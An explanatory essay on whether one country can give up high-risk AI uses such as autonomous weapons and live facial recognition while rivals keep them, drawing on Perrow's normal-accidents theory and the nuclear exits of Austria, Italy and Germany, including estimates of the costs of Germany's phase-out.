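# Whether one country can give up high-risk AI uses while rivals keep them

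## What does it mean for a country to give up a high-risk AI use?

Giving up a technology means making a lasting national decision not to use it, either at all or for a stated purpose. Austria did so in 1978, when its voters refused to let a finished nuclear power station start up. Campaigners and some governments now want similar decisions about artificial intelligence, above all about its high-risk uses, meaning those whose failure or abuse could do severe harm. Examples include choosing whom to kill and identifying people in public on a mass scale. A government considering such a decision also has to consider its rivals, the countries and firms that gain a relative advantage if it gives up the use.

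An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. For example, a drone might circle over a road, compare its camera footage with a stored description of an enemy vehicle, and strike when the two match. A defence ministry that fears the software will mistake a school bus for a troop carrier can order its forces never to field such drones. That order doesn't bind the army across the border, whose drones may act faster because nobody has to approve each strike.

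Live facial recognition is a civilian use of AI that a country might give up. Police cameras scan the faces of passers-by, software compares them with a watchlist of wanted people, and officers nearby stop anyone who seems to match. London's Metropolitan Police tried fixed cameras in the borough of Croydon between October 2025 and March 2026. More than 470,000 people walked past them and officers made 173 arrests (SC Media, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*, 2026), or about one arrest for every 2,700 passers-by. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) repeats the police's figure of 10.5% less crime in the area than a year earlier, but a before-and-after comparison for one district cannot show how much the cameras contributed. Opponents point to a man whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Collings's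 *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live Face Recognition* (2026) reports that eight organisations asked another English force in August 2026 to halt its planned roll-out.

The British government decided in November 2026 to keep live facial recognition and regulate it. Under the planned law, police may use facial recognition only where they believe wanted people could be present, independent testers must check the software for bias, and a new watchdog can ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules. The same government is spending £11 million to triple the number of camera vans. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) lists supporting the adoption of further biometric tools among the law's aims. Regulation like this sets conditions on a use but can still allow it to grow. The civil liberties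 group Big Brother Watch wants the Metropolitan Police to stop until Parliament has legislated, which would be a pause. Giving up live facial recognition would mean stopping permanently.

### Perrow's case for abandoning some technologies

The best-known argument that a society should abandon certain technologies comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He based it on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979. According to *Book Review* (Piccard, 2011), a guide to the book for students at Ohio University, two pumps in the secondary cooling circuit stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal and set off a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but they pushed against valves that somebody had closed during maintenance two days before, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights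 that might have alerted the operators. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release it but then jammed open. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, but not whether it had closed. Over the next 140 minutes a third of the coolant drained away.

Perrow pointed out in *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia article, that any one of these faults would have been easy to handle alone. Together they misled operators who acted as they had learned to, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

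Perrow drew two concepts from the accident. A system has interactive complexity when separate failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot make sense of in time. Faults at two points on an assembly line will not interact, but a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, so trouble in one place can surface somewhere unexpected. A system is tightly coupled when its steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, nobody can pause the process or swap in a substitute, and a failure spreads before anyone can contain it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled, but its failures are easy to understand. Perrow judged nuclear plants to be both complex and tightly coupled.

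Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable in a system with both properties. No component, procedure or operator is perfect, so small failures keep occurring, and eventually a few will coincide in a way that the safeguards do not cover. Adding safeguards does not solve this, because each is another part that can fail; one of the four faults at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device. Better management does not solve it either. A tightly coupled system needs central control, since only the people at the top can see the whole system and there is no time to confer, but if the system is also complex, its operators need the freedom to act on their own judgement, since only they can work out what is going wrong. Perrow doubted that any organisation could provide both at once.

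Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are very rare. Catastrophes are rarer still. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people in December 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad. None had the same combination of wind, warning time and nearby population as Bhopal. Perrow suspected that people in power keep building such systems partly because it is hard for a single accident to kill thousands.

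Perrow chose which technologies to give up by weighing each one's net catastrophic potential against the cost of its alternatives, not just by whether its accidents were unavoidable. Piccard describes the chart Perrow used for this. Perrow thought society should abandon technologies with high catastrophic potential and cheap alternatives, and he put nuclear power and nuclear weapons in this group. He would restrict technologies that were somewhat less dangerous or somewhat harder to replace, including some marine transport and DNA research. He thought society should tolerate and improve everything else, including mining, air traffic control and chemical plants. Perrow judged chemical plants complex and tightly coupled, as he did reactors, but still did not want to abolish them. The Bhopal disaster followed within the year, so tolerating chemical plants did harm too, although Perrow attributed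 the disaster to avoidable mistakes.

Perrow's later statements vary in severity. In the encyclopedia article, he accepted drastic downsizing or redesign instead of abandonment and thought engineers might eventually make reactors highly reliable. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima plant, Perrow (2011) wrote that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist".

The main reply came from high-reliability theory, developed by Berkeley researchers who studied organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, described flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where young crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck and almost everyone aboard moves on within about forty months. They credited the ships' performance to constant retraining and to a rule, unusual in the military,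 that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must halt flights on seeing a danger and is not punished for a mistaken call. If they are right, an organisation can have both central control and local freedom by switching between them. The blog post *High reliability organizations* explains that high-reliability theorists also see redundancy, such as backup equipment and duplicate checks, as a source of safety, whereas Perrow thought it created new ways to fail. The political scientist Scott Sagan later used both theories to examine accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces and, by Perrow's account, found high-reliability theory inadequate. In any case, the carriers' standard is hard to meet. When the Navy cut one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the Berkeley team saw the risks to crew and equipment rise.

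Leveson, Dulac and colleagues fault both schools of thought for vague definitions in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They note that no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident in over sixty years and that airlines have very few crashes, though Perrow classed both systems as complex and tightly coupled. Mining, which he ranked as simpler, has always been dangerous. This is a little unfair to Perrow, who held that accidents in simple systems are preventable, not that they are rare. Their better point is that risk depends on a system's particular design and cannot be inferred from its industry. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft. For a government drafting a ban, this suggests that "nuclear power" or "AI" may be too broad a category to give up, and that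 a stated use may be about the right scope.

Perrow's theory also covers only accidents. He left aside harms from normal operation, such as smoke from burning coal, so a camera network that correctly identifies every person at a protest would fall outside the theory too. His two questions for sorting technologies are easier to apply to AI: how bad could the harm be, and what would we lose by doing without the technology?

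### The missing rival

Neither question covers other countries. Perrow asked what a society should do, and did not work out what follows if its neighbours and competitors do otherwise. He knew the argument from rivalry and distrusted it. In the closing lines of the 1999 edition, which the internet research group CAIDA posted as *normal accidents*, he warned readers against accepting that "military superiority and private profits are worth the risks". He did discuss one case of commercial competition, the race between American and Japanese firms in genetic engineering, and argued that the public would enjoy the same products whichever country's firms sold them. This may well be true of the benefits, but it leaves open whether strict American rules would prevent an accident or only move it to another laboratory.

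The omission matters more with nuclear weapons. How much a country loses by doing without them depends on who else has them, so there is no fixed cost of alternatives to plot on a chart. Autonomous weapons raise the same difficulty. A country can judge them too dangerous by Perrow's standards, but how much it would lose by abandoning them still depends on what other countries do.

### Use, development, making and selling

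A country can give up using a technology, developing it, making it, or selling it abroad, and it can give up any one of these without the others. A parliament that bars its own police from scanning crowds with cameras, but lets a domestic company export the scanning system, has given up only use. The ban protects citizens at home, but the company's foreign customers can still buy and use the system.

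Development is the hardest of the four to give up for AI, because the work is rarely specific to one purpose. Software that picks faces out of a crowd has much in common with software that unlocks a phone by face, and a program that finds tanks for a human drone pilot needs little change to do the same for an autonomous drone. An army may also want to keep studying a weapon it has renounced, in order to defend against it. That knowledge would make it easier to take up the weapon again, and rivals will take this into account when they judge how much the renunciation is worth.

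Giving up making a product has little effect by itself if the country can buy the same product from abroad. Giving up selling is the only one of the four that directly affects what foreign governments can do, and only if they have no other supplier. Announcements often don't make clear which of these a country is giving up. A minister who says that the country "will not have killer robots" may be talking only about its own army.

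### Four effects of giving something up

Whether a country is safer for having given something up depends on four effects, and Perrow's chart captures only part of one of them.

Substitution covers what the country uses instead of the abandoned technology and the risks this brings. Perrow counted the cost of alternatives but left routine pollution out of his analysis, so a society that shut its reactors and burned coal would look safer on his chart than it was. A likely substitute for live facial recognition in policing is retrospective facial recognition, which compares recorded images with police files after the event. The Home Office expects to offer forces a new algorithm for this from 2027. Retrospective use avoids the risk that police will mistakenly stop passers-by on the spot, but it can still lead to the wrong suspect. An army without autonomous weapons might use pilot-controlled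 drones or more artillery, and these would have quite different consequences for civilians.

Cross-border exposure is the harm a country suffers when others use a technology outside its territory. Giving up the technology at home does not directly reduce this harm. For live facial recognition the exposure is modest, since foreign police cameras capture a country's citizens mainly when they travel. For autonomous weapons it may account for most of the harm. A country that renounces them avoids mistakes by its own software but still faces the whole risk from its enemy's weapons, possibly with a weaker defence against them.

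Leakage is the share of an abandoned activity that other actors take up because it was abandoned. If a country's firms stop exporting 100 surveillance systems a year and foreign firms sell 60 more as a result, leakage is 60%. Leakage is hard to measure because sales the foreign firms would have made anyway do not count, and nobody can observe how many those would have been. It also depends on what is given up. Police forces abroad do not scan more faces because London scans fewer, but a customer who loses one supplier of cameras will usually look for another. Even with leakage well below 100%, total harm can rise if the new suppliers or users cause more expected harm per unit of use. This has to be shown case by case, partly because exporters have an interest in believing it.

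A country that gives up a technology can make others more or less likely to do the same. If it manages without the technology, other governments have evidence that they could too, and a legal text to copy. Its diplomats can also propose a treaty whose terms their own country already meets. If going first turns out badly, other governments have a reason not to follow. The effect of military restraint is especially hard to predict, because one neighbour may be reassured and slow its own weapons programme while another sees an opening and speeds up.

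## How did Austria and Italy give up nuclear power, and did the decisions last?

Austria and Italy both gave up nuclear power after referendums. Austria did so in 1978, before its only plant had produced any electricity, and Italy between 1987 and 1990, when it already had working reactors. Neither made its decision depend on what its neighbours did. Austria has kept to its decision for 48 years. Italy has twice passed laws to return to nuclear power, most recently in 2026, but has not yet built a new reactor.

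### Austria's finished plant

Austria's conservative People's Party (ÖVP) government chose in 1968 to build the country's first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube. Construction began under its successors, the Social Democrats (SPÖ) of Chancellor Bruno Kreisky. The operating company said in a television advertisement that the plant would protect Austrians from extortion by oil suppliers, according to *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant* by the House of Austrian History (hdgö), a Vienna museum. As late as 1976, radio reports described terrible consequences for the electricity supply if the plant did not start, according to the sound archive Österreichische Mediathek.

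By then a protest movement was disputing whether Austria needed the plant, how dangerous it was and where the waste would go. The conservation group Naturschutzbund recalls strong resistance in the Waldviertel, the planned storage site for the waste, and in Vorarlberg, where people were also campaigning against a Swiss nuclear plant near the border.

Kreisky strongly supported the Zwentendorf plant. According to hdgö's *1974–1978*, he first tried to win over individual ÖVP members of parliament, and when that failed he turned to a referendum, which his own party's youth wing had proposed. He was under pressure from large demonstrations, but he also expected to win. Naturschutzbund writes that the government took a clear Yes for granted. The ballot paper asked whether an act of 28 June 1978 on the peaceful use of nuclear energy, which would have let the plant start operating, should become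 law (Zeinhofer 2020, *Volksabstimmungen*).

Party politics then shaped much of the campaign. The ÖVP, whose own government had ordered the plant, had withdrawn its support in 1977. Kreisky hinted that he might step down if he lost, telling voters, "I do not want to say that I will definitely not resign." The hint gave his opponents a reason to vote No whatever they thought of reactors, and ÖVP members campaigned harder. Some SPÖ politicians and the tabloid *Kronen Zeitung* also opposed the plant.

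On 5 November 1978, 50.47% voted No on a turnout of 64%. The margin was about 30,000 votes out of some 3.2 million, so the plant would have started if one voter in 200 had switched sides. The result was so close that Kreisky's hint may well have decided it. He stayed in office, and his party won the general election the following year. The vote took place almost five months before the accident at Three Mile Island, so Austrians were not responding to a reactor disaster.

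Parliament banned the use of nuclear energy for electricity in December 1978, but the owners went on maintaining the plant, and Kreisky and the SPÖ-led government after him explored ways to start it. In March 1985 the shareholders agreed on what they called a secret liquidation. They began selling the fuel rods and other parts, and the trained staff found work elsewhere in the energy industry or at German reactors. The project had cost about 14 billion schillings, or roughly €1 billion. Although hdgö credits the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 with ending the last plans to start the plant, the owners had agreed to liquidate it a year earlier. Austria's constitution now forbids putting a nuclear power plant into operation.

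### Italy's three questions

Italian campaigners could not ask voters whether to close the reactors, because a petition can force a national referendum only on repealing all or part of an existing law. They therefore picked three provisions that supported the nuclear programme. They registered their petitions in early May 1986, less than two weeks after the Chernobyl explosion, and handed in more than 950,000 signatures for each that August. Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 25/1987* (1987), the ruling in which Italy's constitutional court let the votes go ahead, sets out the provisions. Buonomo and Bonanni (2011), in *Il referendum sull'energia nucleare*, a research dossier for the Italian Senate, give the results of the vote on 8 and 9 November 1987:

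- **Choosing sites.** If local authorities had not settled on a site for a nuclear plant within a legal deadline, a committee of ministers could choose one. The question was whether to abolish this power, and 80.6% voted Yes.
- **Paying host communities.** ENEL, the state electricity monopoly, had to pay municipalities and regions that hosted coal or nuclear plants. For a new nuclear plant the rate was 12,000 lire per kilowatt of capacity, or 12 billion lire for a plant of 1,000 megawatts, with further payments for the electricity it produced. Abolishing the payments, for coal as well as nuclear, won 79.7%.
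- **Building abroad.** A 1973 law let ENEL set up companies with foreign firms, or buy stakes in them, for certain purposes. The question was whether to strike building and operating nuclear plants from the list, and 71.9% voted Yes.

The question about foreign plants in practice concerned Superphénix, a fast-breeder reactor in France in which ENEL had a share. Many voters went against their party's advice on this question. La Repubblica (1987) calculated that the parties recommending a No had about 43% of the vote between them, but No got only 28%. L'Unità (1987), the Communist Party's newspaper and not a neutral source, estimated that less than a third of Christian Democrat voters had followed their party's advice.

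None of the three Yes votes closed a reactor. Buonomo and Bonanni find no legal obstacle to generating nuclear power in Italy between 1987 and 2008, and describe the exit as a political choice to treat the votes as a rejection of the technology. The historical article *L'ultimo respiro del nucleare italiano* notes that the questions did not explicitly propose abandoning nuclear power, but that some politicians and some of the public read them as doing so. That reading was fair. Everyone had campaigned for or against nuclear power, as l'Unità pointed out the day after the vote, and the repeal did make new plants less attractive, because host communities would no longer get the payments and the government could no longer overrule communities that refused.

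Italy took another two and a half years, under three governments, to close its plants. In December 1987 the Chamber of Deputies asked for a five-year moratorium on new plants. Prime Minister Giovanni Goria wanted to continue with nuclear power within the limits the referendums had set, but his government suspended work on a second plant at Trino, closed the one at Latina and ordered safety checks on the remaining two. His successor, Ciriaco De Mita, announced in 1988 that Italy would convert an unfinished nuclear plant at Montalto di Castro to another fuel and pull out of Superphénix. On 12 June 1990 the Chamber voted to shut the last two plants, Caorso and Trino, permanently. Giulio Andreotti, the prime minister who accepted that vote, later said publicly that the referendums had not obliged him to do so.

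### What became of the ban on building abroad

Italy went further than most countries that gave up nuclear power by also barring an Italian company, ENEL, from reactors abroad. This exclusion was also the first part of the decision that Italy formally undid. A 1991 law removed the general ban on ENEL forming companies with others, and in 1992 ENEL became a joint-stock company. A 2004 law then expressly allowed Italian electricity producers to build and run plants abroad, partly so that they could import the power.

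ENEL used this freedom in 2006 to buy two-thirds of Slovenské elektrárne, the Slovak power company, which owned working reactors and two half-built ones at Mochovce. Work on the unfinished pair resumed in 2008. By 2009 ENEL also controlled Endesa, a Spanish utility with shares in several reactors. ENEL was therefore producing nuclear power again, though Italy itself produced none. The case shows that a ban on domestic use does little to restrict a country's firms abroad once the separate rule about foreign business is gone. It doesn't show leakage in the strict sense, because Slovakia and Spain had built or begun these reactors for their own reasons, and ENEL would have wanted to expand abroad anyway.

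### Italy's two attempts to return

Between 2008 and 2010 the Italian parliament and government passed new laws for building reactors in Italy. Opponents again petitioned for repeal, and the constitutional court approved their question in January 2011, two months before the Fukushima accident in Japan. The government responded to Fukushima with a moratorium of at least a year, but the referendum went ahead in June, and 94% voted against new reactors. Fukushima probably enlarged that majority, but it did not cause the referendum.

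Italy's second attempt to return to nuclear power is under way. The Chamber of Deputies approved a bill by 155 votes to 86 in June 2026, and the Senate passed it by 81 to 51 on 23 September. The energy minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, dates the law to 15 October and says it gives the government a year to write the detailed rules, according to Italpress' *Pichetto "Presto i decreti attuativi sul nucleare, sul gas Italia al sicuro"* (2026). On 2 December he told the Chamber that his ministry was finishing the drafts and hoped to start discussing them with the prime minister's office and other ministries that month, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Nucleare*.

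The law does not authorise any reactors or name any sites. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) explains that the government still has to decide which designs to permit, how to license them and what to do with the waste. Italy has no permanent store even for the waste from its old plants, because no suitable community has agreed to host one. The law also promises compensation to areas that accept a plant, much like the payments that voters abolished in 1987. Pichetto Fratin has suggested that the first plants could start in 2033 or 2034.

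Italian opinion seems to have moved toward nuclear power. In a June 2026 poll cited in ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026), about 55% of Italians supported next-generation nuclear plants, and support was strongest among people too young to remember Chernobyl. This is weak evidence of how people would vote, because it is one poll and nobody has proposed specific sites for the plants. Opponents could still try for a third referendum. The minister said in June that he did not fear one, according to Sky TG24's *Pichetto Fratin* (2026), and in July that it would be absurd, according to QdS's *Nucleare, Pichetto* (2026).

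Other countries have reversed nuclear phase-outs more easily, usually because they still had reactors to keep. Belgium's parliament repealed its 2003 phase-out law in May 2025. Sweden decided after a 1980 referendum to close all its reactors by 2010, but it closed only two under that policy and voted in 2010 to allow replacements.

### Why could they act alone?

Austria and Italy gave no foreign army an advantage by doing without reactors. Both had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by 1975, so they had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. A civil programme does give a country expertise that it could use to build a bomb, but this did not decide either exit. Austrians argued about economic need, accidents and waste, and the Italian government now argues for returning to nuclear power on the grounds of energy security, climate targets and industry.

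European law also left them free to give up nuclear power. Italy belonged to Euratom, the European organisation that promotes civil nuclear energy, so its constitutional court had to check that the referendums did not breach the Euratom treaty. In 1987 the court held that the three provisions put to a vote were matters of domestic policy, and in 2011 it held that the treaty did not oblige any member to build reactors or keep them running.

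Italy's exit from nuclear power benefited its commercial rivals, though not its military ones. Italy became one of Europe's largest consumers of electricity from its neighbours' nuclear plants, and those neighbours kept the reactor industry that Italy was losing. Pichetto Fratin appealed to this when he told senators that Italy could not stand idly by while other countries developed the technology, as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026). The French state utility EDF and its subsidiary Nuward, with Italian firms as partners, lead one of the groups that hope to build Italy's first new reactor by 2035. Italy lost orders and depended on foreign suppliers, but it could tolerate this for decades.

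Being able to change course later also made the decisions easier, at least for the politicians. Goria's government could accept a five-year moratorium without saying that Italy had finished with nuclear power, and Austria's Social Democrats could respect the vote while the plant stood ready. But reversal became harder with time. In 1979 Austria would only have had to change the law, because the plant was already built. After 1985 it would also have needed new fuel and new staff, and eventually a new plant. Italy now has to set up a nuclear safety authority, train specialists and find sites before anyone can build, and industry estimates put the cost of a single small reactor of 300 megawatts at €3 billion to €6 billion. If the minister's forecast holds, the first new plant will open 43 years after the last Italian closure. Michele Governatori of the Italian climate think tank ECCO expects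 the new rules to show that few private investors are interested.

Voters can also block a reversal, as they did with Italy's 2008 plan to return to nuclear power, which did not fail for technical reasons. "Reversible at a price" therefore describes what a country could do, but not whether its citizens will allow it.

Both countries also had other ways to get electricity. The shortages that Austrian radio reports had warned of did not happen. Austria had plenty of hydropower, and it replaced Zwentendorf with a coal-fired power station at nearby Dürnrohr, which caused pollution of its own. Expanding hydropower also led to conflict in 1984, when protesters opposed a planned dam at Hainburg, further down the Danube. Italy relied on imported fuel and electricity, and its government now argues that Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed how risky this was.

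Italy gave up nuclear power by its own decision, but it could rely on imported electricity because other countries kept their reactors. If France had closed its reactors too, Italy would have had less electricity to buy and would have paid more for it. Giving up a weapon is usually harder when a neighbour keeps it, and the nearest equivalent to importing electricity would be protection by an ally that still has the weapon.

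Austria and Italy also had little nuclear power to give up. Austria's Zwentendorf plant had never supplied any electricity, and Italy's reactors had provided only about a twentieth of the country's electricity at their peak. Germany, which closed its last reactors in 2023, had much more to replace.

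## What replaced Germany's nuclear power?

At the start of 2011, Germany's 17 reactors made about a quarter of its electricity. All of them have since closed, and Germans still dispute whether coal or renewable energy took their place. Both camps cite accurate figures, but one compares German electricity before and after the closures, while the other compares electricity after the closures with an estimate of what would have happened if the reactors had kept running.

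### Twelve years of closures

In 2000 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens first decided to end nuclear power. According to the think tank Agora Energiewende, an agreement with the electricity companies limited the reactors' lifetimes and total output, so that the last would close by the early 2020s. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government of conservatives and liberals extended those lifetimes. The Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011, and on 15 March the government took eight older reactors offline. About 250,000 people joined protests across Germany in the weeks after the accident. By August a new law had made the eight closures permanent, and the government had set 2022 as the deadline for closing the last reactors.

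Germany closed one more reactor in each of 2015, 2017 and 2019. It closed another three at the end of 2021 (World Nuclear News, *German energy minister calls nuclear phase-out 'huge mistake'*). The government kept the last three, with a combined capacity of 4.3 gigawatts, running for a few extra months because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made Europe's energy supply uncertain. They closed on 15 April 2023.

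The minister in that headline is Katherina Reiche, who was speaking in March 2026. Chancellor Friedrich Merz also regrets the exit but says that Germany cannot undo it. DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026) explains that his Social Democratic coalition partners are opposed, so he would need the votes of the far-right AfD, with which he refuses to work. The head of RWE, Germany's largest electricity producer, said that a private company could not invest in small reactors as things stood, because no supplier would commit to a price and a construction time. Supporters are still calling for a restart. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* reports that people who once ran the plants have told the government that a restart is technically feasible, and Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026) reports a similar appeal in November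 from the expert council of the think tank R21.

### How the other power stations would have run

The most detailed estimate of what replaced the reactors comes from Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, which covers the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. Coal became cheaper, gas became more expensive and Germany's renewable capacity more than doubled over the same period, so comparing the years before and after would not have isolated the effect of the closures. The economists instead estimated how every other power station would have run if the ten reactors had stayed open.

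The economists trained a random forest, a statistical model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on about 4.5 million hourly records of how hard individual power stations were running. The records began in 2015, when plant-by-plant data became available. The model predicted each station's hourly output from electricity demand, the weather, the station's running costs and technical features, and which other stations were available. They treated each cross-border power line as another station, counting imports as positive output and exports as negative.

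They then ran the model twice for every hour from 2010 to 2017. The first run used actual conditions. For the second, they assumed that the closed reactors would have run at 80% of capacity and subtracted that output from the demand the other stations had to meet. The difference between the two runs is their estimate of the closures' effect. The model explained only 61% of the hourly variation in data not used to fit it, but it explained 93% of the variation in annual averages, which matter more for this purpose.

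The closures removed 53.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) of nuclear electricity a year, in a country that generates around 440 TWh. Hard coal supplied more than half of the replacement, 28.5 TWh. Net imports supplied 10.2 TWh and gas 8.3 TWh, and most of the rest came from lignite, a softer and dirtier coal. The net imports were mostly electricity that Germany would otherwise have exported, since it sold more electricity abroad than it bought throughout those years. Its net exports grew from 3.5 TWh in 2010 to 33.5 TWh in 2017.

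Jarvis and colleagues put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year:

- **Deaths from air pollution:** $8.7 billion, from about 1,100 extra deaths a year at $7.9 million each.
- **Climate damage:** $1.8 billion, from 36 million extra tonnes of carbon dioxide at $50 a tonne.
- **Higher running costs:** $1.6 billion, because coal and gas stations cost more to run than reactors.
- **Illness from air pollution:** $0.2 billion.
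- **Avoided accidents and nuclear waste:** a saving of $0.2 billion.

The result therefore depends largely on the deaths, which the researchers estimated in two ways. The first combined the pollution that power stations report with published estimates of the health damage around large coal plants, and gave $8.7 billion. The second used readings from air monitors near the stations and gave $4.3 billion. The researchers called the two results remarkably consistent, which overstates their agreement, since one is about twice the other. But the lower figure leaves out most of the people the smoke reaches, because it counts only those living within 20 kilometres of a station, about 7.5% of Germans.

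The total cost depends as much on the value assigned to a life as on the number of deaths. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses about $3 million for Germany, which lowers the total to $6.4 billion a year.

### Why the later estimate is lower

The journal version, by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) under the same title, puts the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Its main finding is still that coal and net imports replaced most of the lost electricity and that air pollution caused most of the cost. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022), a summary for general readers, mentions data up to 2019 and an allowance for faster investment in renewables.

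Renewables probably explain only a small part of the drop in the estimated cost. The 2019 paper included a side calculation in which Germany would have produced 30 TWh less renewable electricity by 2017 without the exit, and this reduced the annual cost only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. The change of currency doesn't explain much either, because $12.2 billion was roughly €11 billion in 2017. A lower or more varied valuation of the deaths would be enough to close the gap, since using the OECD's value alone brings the 2019 total to between €5 billion and €6 billion, in the middle of the later range. In any case, the figures of 1,100 deaths and $12 billion belong together and come from the earlier version, and the published range is the better one to quote.

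### Coal output fell anyway

*Status Quo* (2024), from the German solar energy institute Fraunhofer ISE, reviews the first year without reactors and concludes that renewables replaced nuclear power. Fossil generation also fell. Innovation4E's *One year after the nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2024) puts fossil generation at about 155 TWh in the twelve months after the last closures and says the 2023 level was the lowest since 1965.

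A simplified example shows how this can be true while Jarvis and colleagues are also right. Suppose a country generates 100 units of electricity: 25 from reactors, 60 from fossil fuels and 15 from renewables. Ten years later it has closed its reactors, renewables supply 40 units, and fossil fuels still supply 60. Compared with ten years earlier, renewables replaced all the nuclear output. But if the country had built the same wind and solar farms and kept its reactors, it would have needed only 35 units from fossil fuels. By that comparison, closing the reactors caused 25 extra units of fossil generation. Germany followed a similar pattern up to 2017, with coal output roughly constant while nuclear output halved.

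Some of the fall in fossil generation after April 2023 was also a return to normal that had little to do with Germany's own reactors. German coal stations ran more than usual in 2022 because many French reactors were out of service and gas was expensive (Burger and Gandhi, 2026, *Electricity generation in Germany in 2025*). Germany exported a net 26.8 TWh that year.

Trade changed even more than generation. Germany went from net exports of about 21 TWh in the year before the last closures to net imports of about 23 TWh in the year after. That swing of 44 TWh is larger than the roughly 30 TWh a year that the last three reactors could have produced at 80% of capacity, so the closures cannot explain all of it. Germany usually imports electricity when producing it at home would cost more, according to the federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), so the imports don't show that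 the country was short of electricity. An energy expert at the chamber of commerce DIHK, which had opposed the last closures, told Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A Germany's nuclear exit one year after* that there was no sign of supply problems for companies.

The first column below comes from Innovation4E, whose fossil figure includes a little oil and waste. The other columns come from the regulator and from *Record high for solar generation in each quarter* (2026), published by its data platform, SMARD.

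| TWh | April 2023 to April 2024 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewables | – | 256 | 258 |
| Coal and gas | about 155 | 155 | 156 |
| Net imports | 23 | 28 | 22 |

Coal generation is still declining. Burger and Gandhi note that lignite generation in 2025 was at its 1961 level and hard coal at its 1952 level. But gas generation rose as lignite fell, so combined generation from coal and gas has hardly changed since the nuclear exit. Renewable generation grew by only half a percent in 2025 because a sunny year and many new solar panels barely made up for weaker wind and low rivers. At the end of that year, Germany had 68 gigawatts of onshore wind capacity, short of the planned 76.5.

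If the last three reactors had still been running in 2025, they would have displaced mainly coal, gas and imports. Their output would have saved little fuel in the 573 hours, about 6.5% of the year, when wholesale prices were negative because inflexible generation exceeded demand. Such hours are becoming more common, so the extra fossil generation caused by each closure should shrink as wind and solar power grow. Some of the fuel would have been saved in neighbouring countries, whose power stations would have exported less to Germany.

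*The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* also concludes that closing the reactors raised emissions. It uses hourly generation data to estimate the emissions, deaths and illnesses that Germany could have avoided by keeping all 17 reactors open.

Defenders of the exit have a better argument than the before-and-after figures. They can argue that Germany built so much renewable capacity because it was closing reactors, so it could not have had both the reactors and the wind farms. This has some merit, since the government raised its target for renewables from 30% to 35% of electricity after the 2011 decision, and the Greens had campaigned against nuclear power since their founding. But for the exit to have caused no extra fossil generation, it would have had to add more than 50 TWh of renewable electricity a year on average between 2011 and 2017. The change of target amounted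 to about 30 TWh, and only by the end of that period. Power station data cannot rule out a larger political effect, but Germany already had an ambitious target before Fukushima, and most Germans also supported renewables for the sake of the climate.

### The accidents that did not happen

Germany closed its reactors to avoid an accident and further nuclear waste, so the benefits of the exit depend on the value of avoiding them. Jarvis and colleagues put that value at $3 for each megawatt-hour of nuclear electricity, which is within the range of earlier estimates. Using ten times that value raised the benefit from $0.2 billion to $2 billion a year, which would still have left a net cost of more than $4 billion even with the OECD's lower value of life. The saving on waste is limited because closing a reactor doesn't remove the waste it has already produced. Germany has yet to find a permanent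 store for that waste, and it never built the one planned at Gorleben in Lower Saxony.

Anyone who shares Perrow's doubts about engineers' accident forecasts may distrust all of these figures. Jarvis and colleagues therefore also calculated how likely an accident would have to be to justify the exit. They assumed the policy brought closures forward by ten years and so reduced nuclear generation over 21 years. At $12 billion a year, the exit would cost about $250 billion. The highest estimate they cite for the cost of the Fukushima accident is $750 billion, so the exit would have been justified only if the chance of such an accident during those 21 years was at least one in three.

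The same calculation with €3 billion a year, the bottom of the 2022 range, gives about one in ten. For comparison, Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's reactors together have a 50% chance of a Fukushima-scale accident every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of those reactors, so if its plants were no safer than average, its chance over 21 years was about 1% at most. The exit would pay for itself only if an accident in Germany were far likelier than this estimate implies, if it cost some ten times as much as Fukushima, or if Germans would pay much more to avoid one large disaster than to avoid the same number of deaths spread over many years.

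That last preference is not irrational, and Perrow shared it. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the exit. But it is easy to hold this preference without noticing the deaths from coal. A reactor accident has an obvious cause and location, whereas nobody can say which of the people who died of heart or lung disease in a given year would have lived if a particular coal plant had run less.

### Comparing a risk with its replacement

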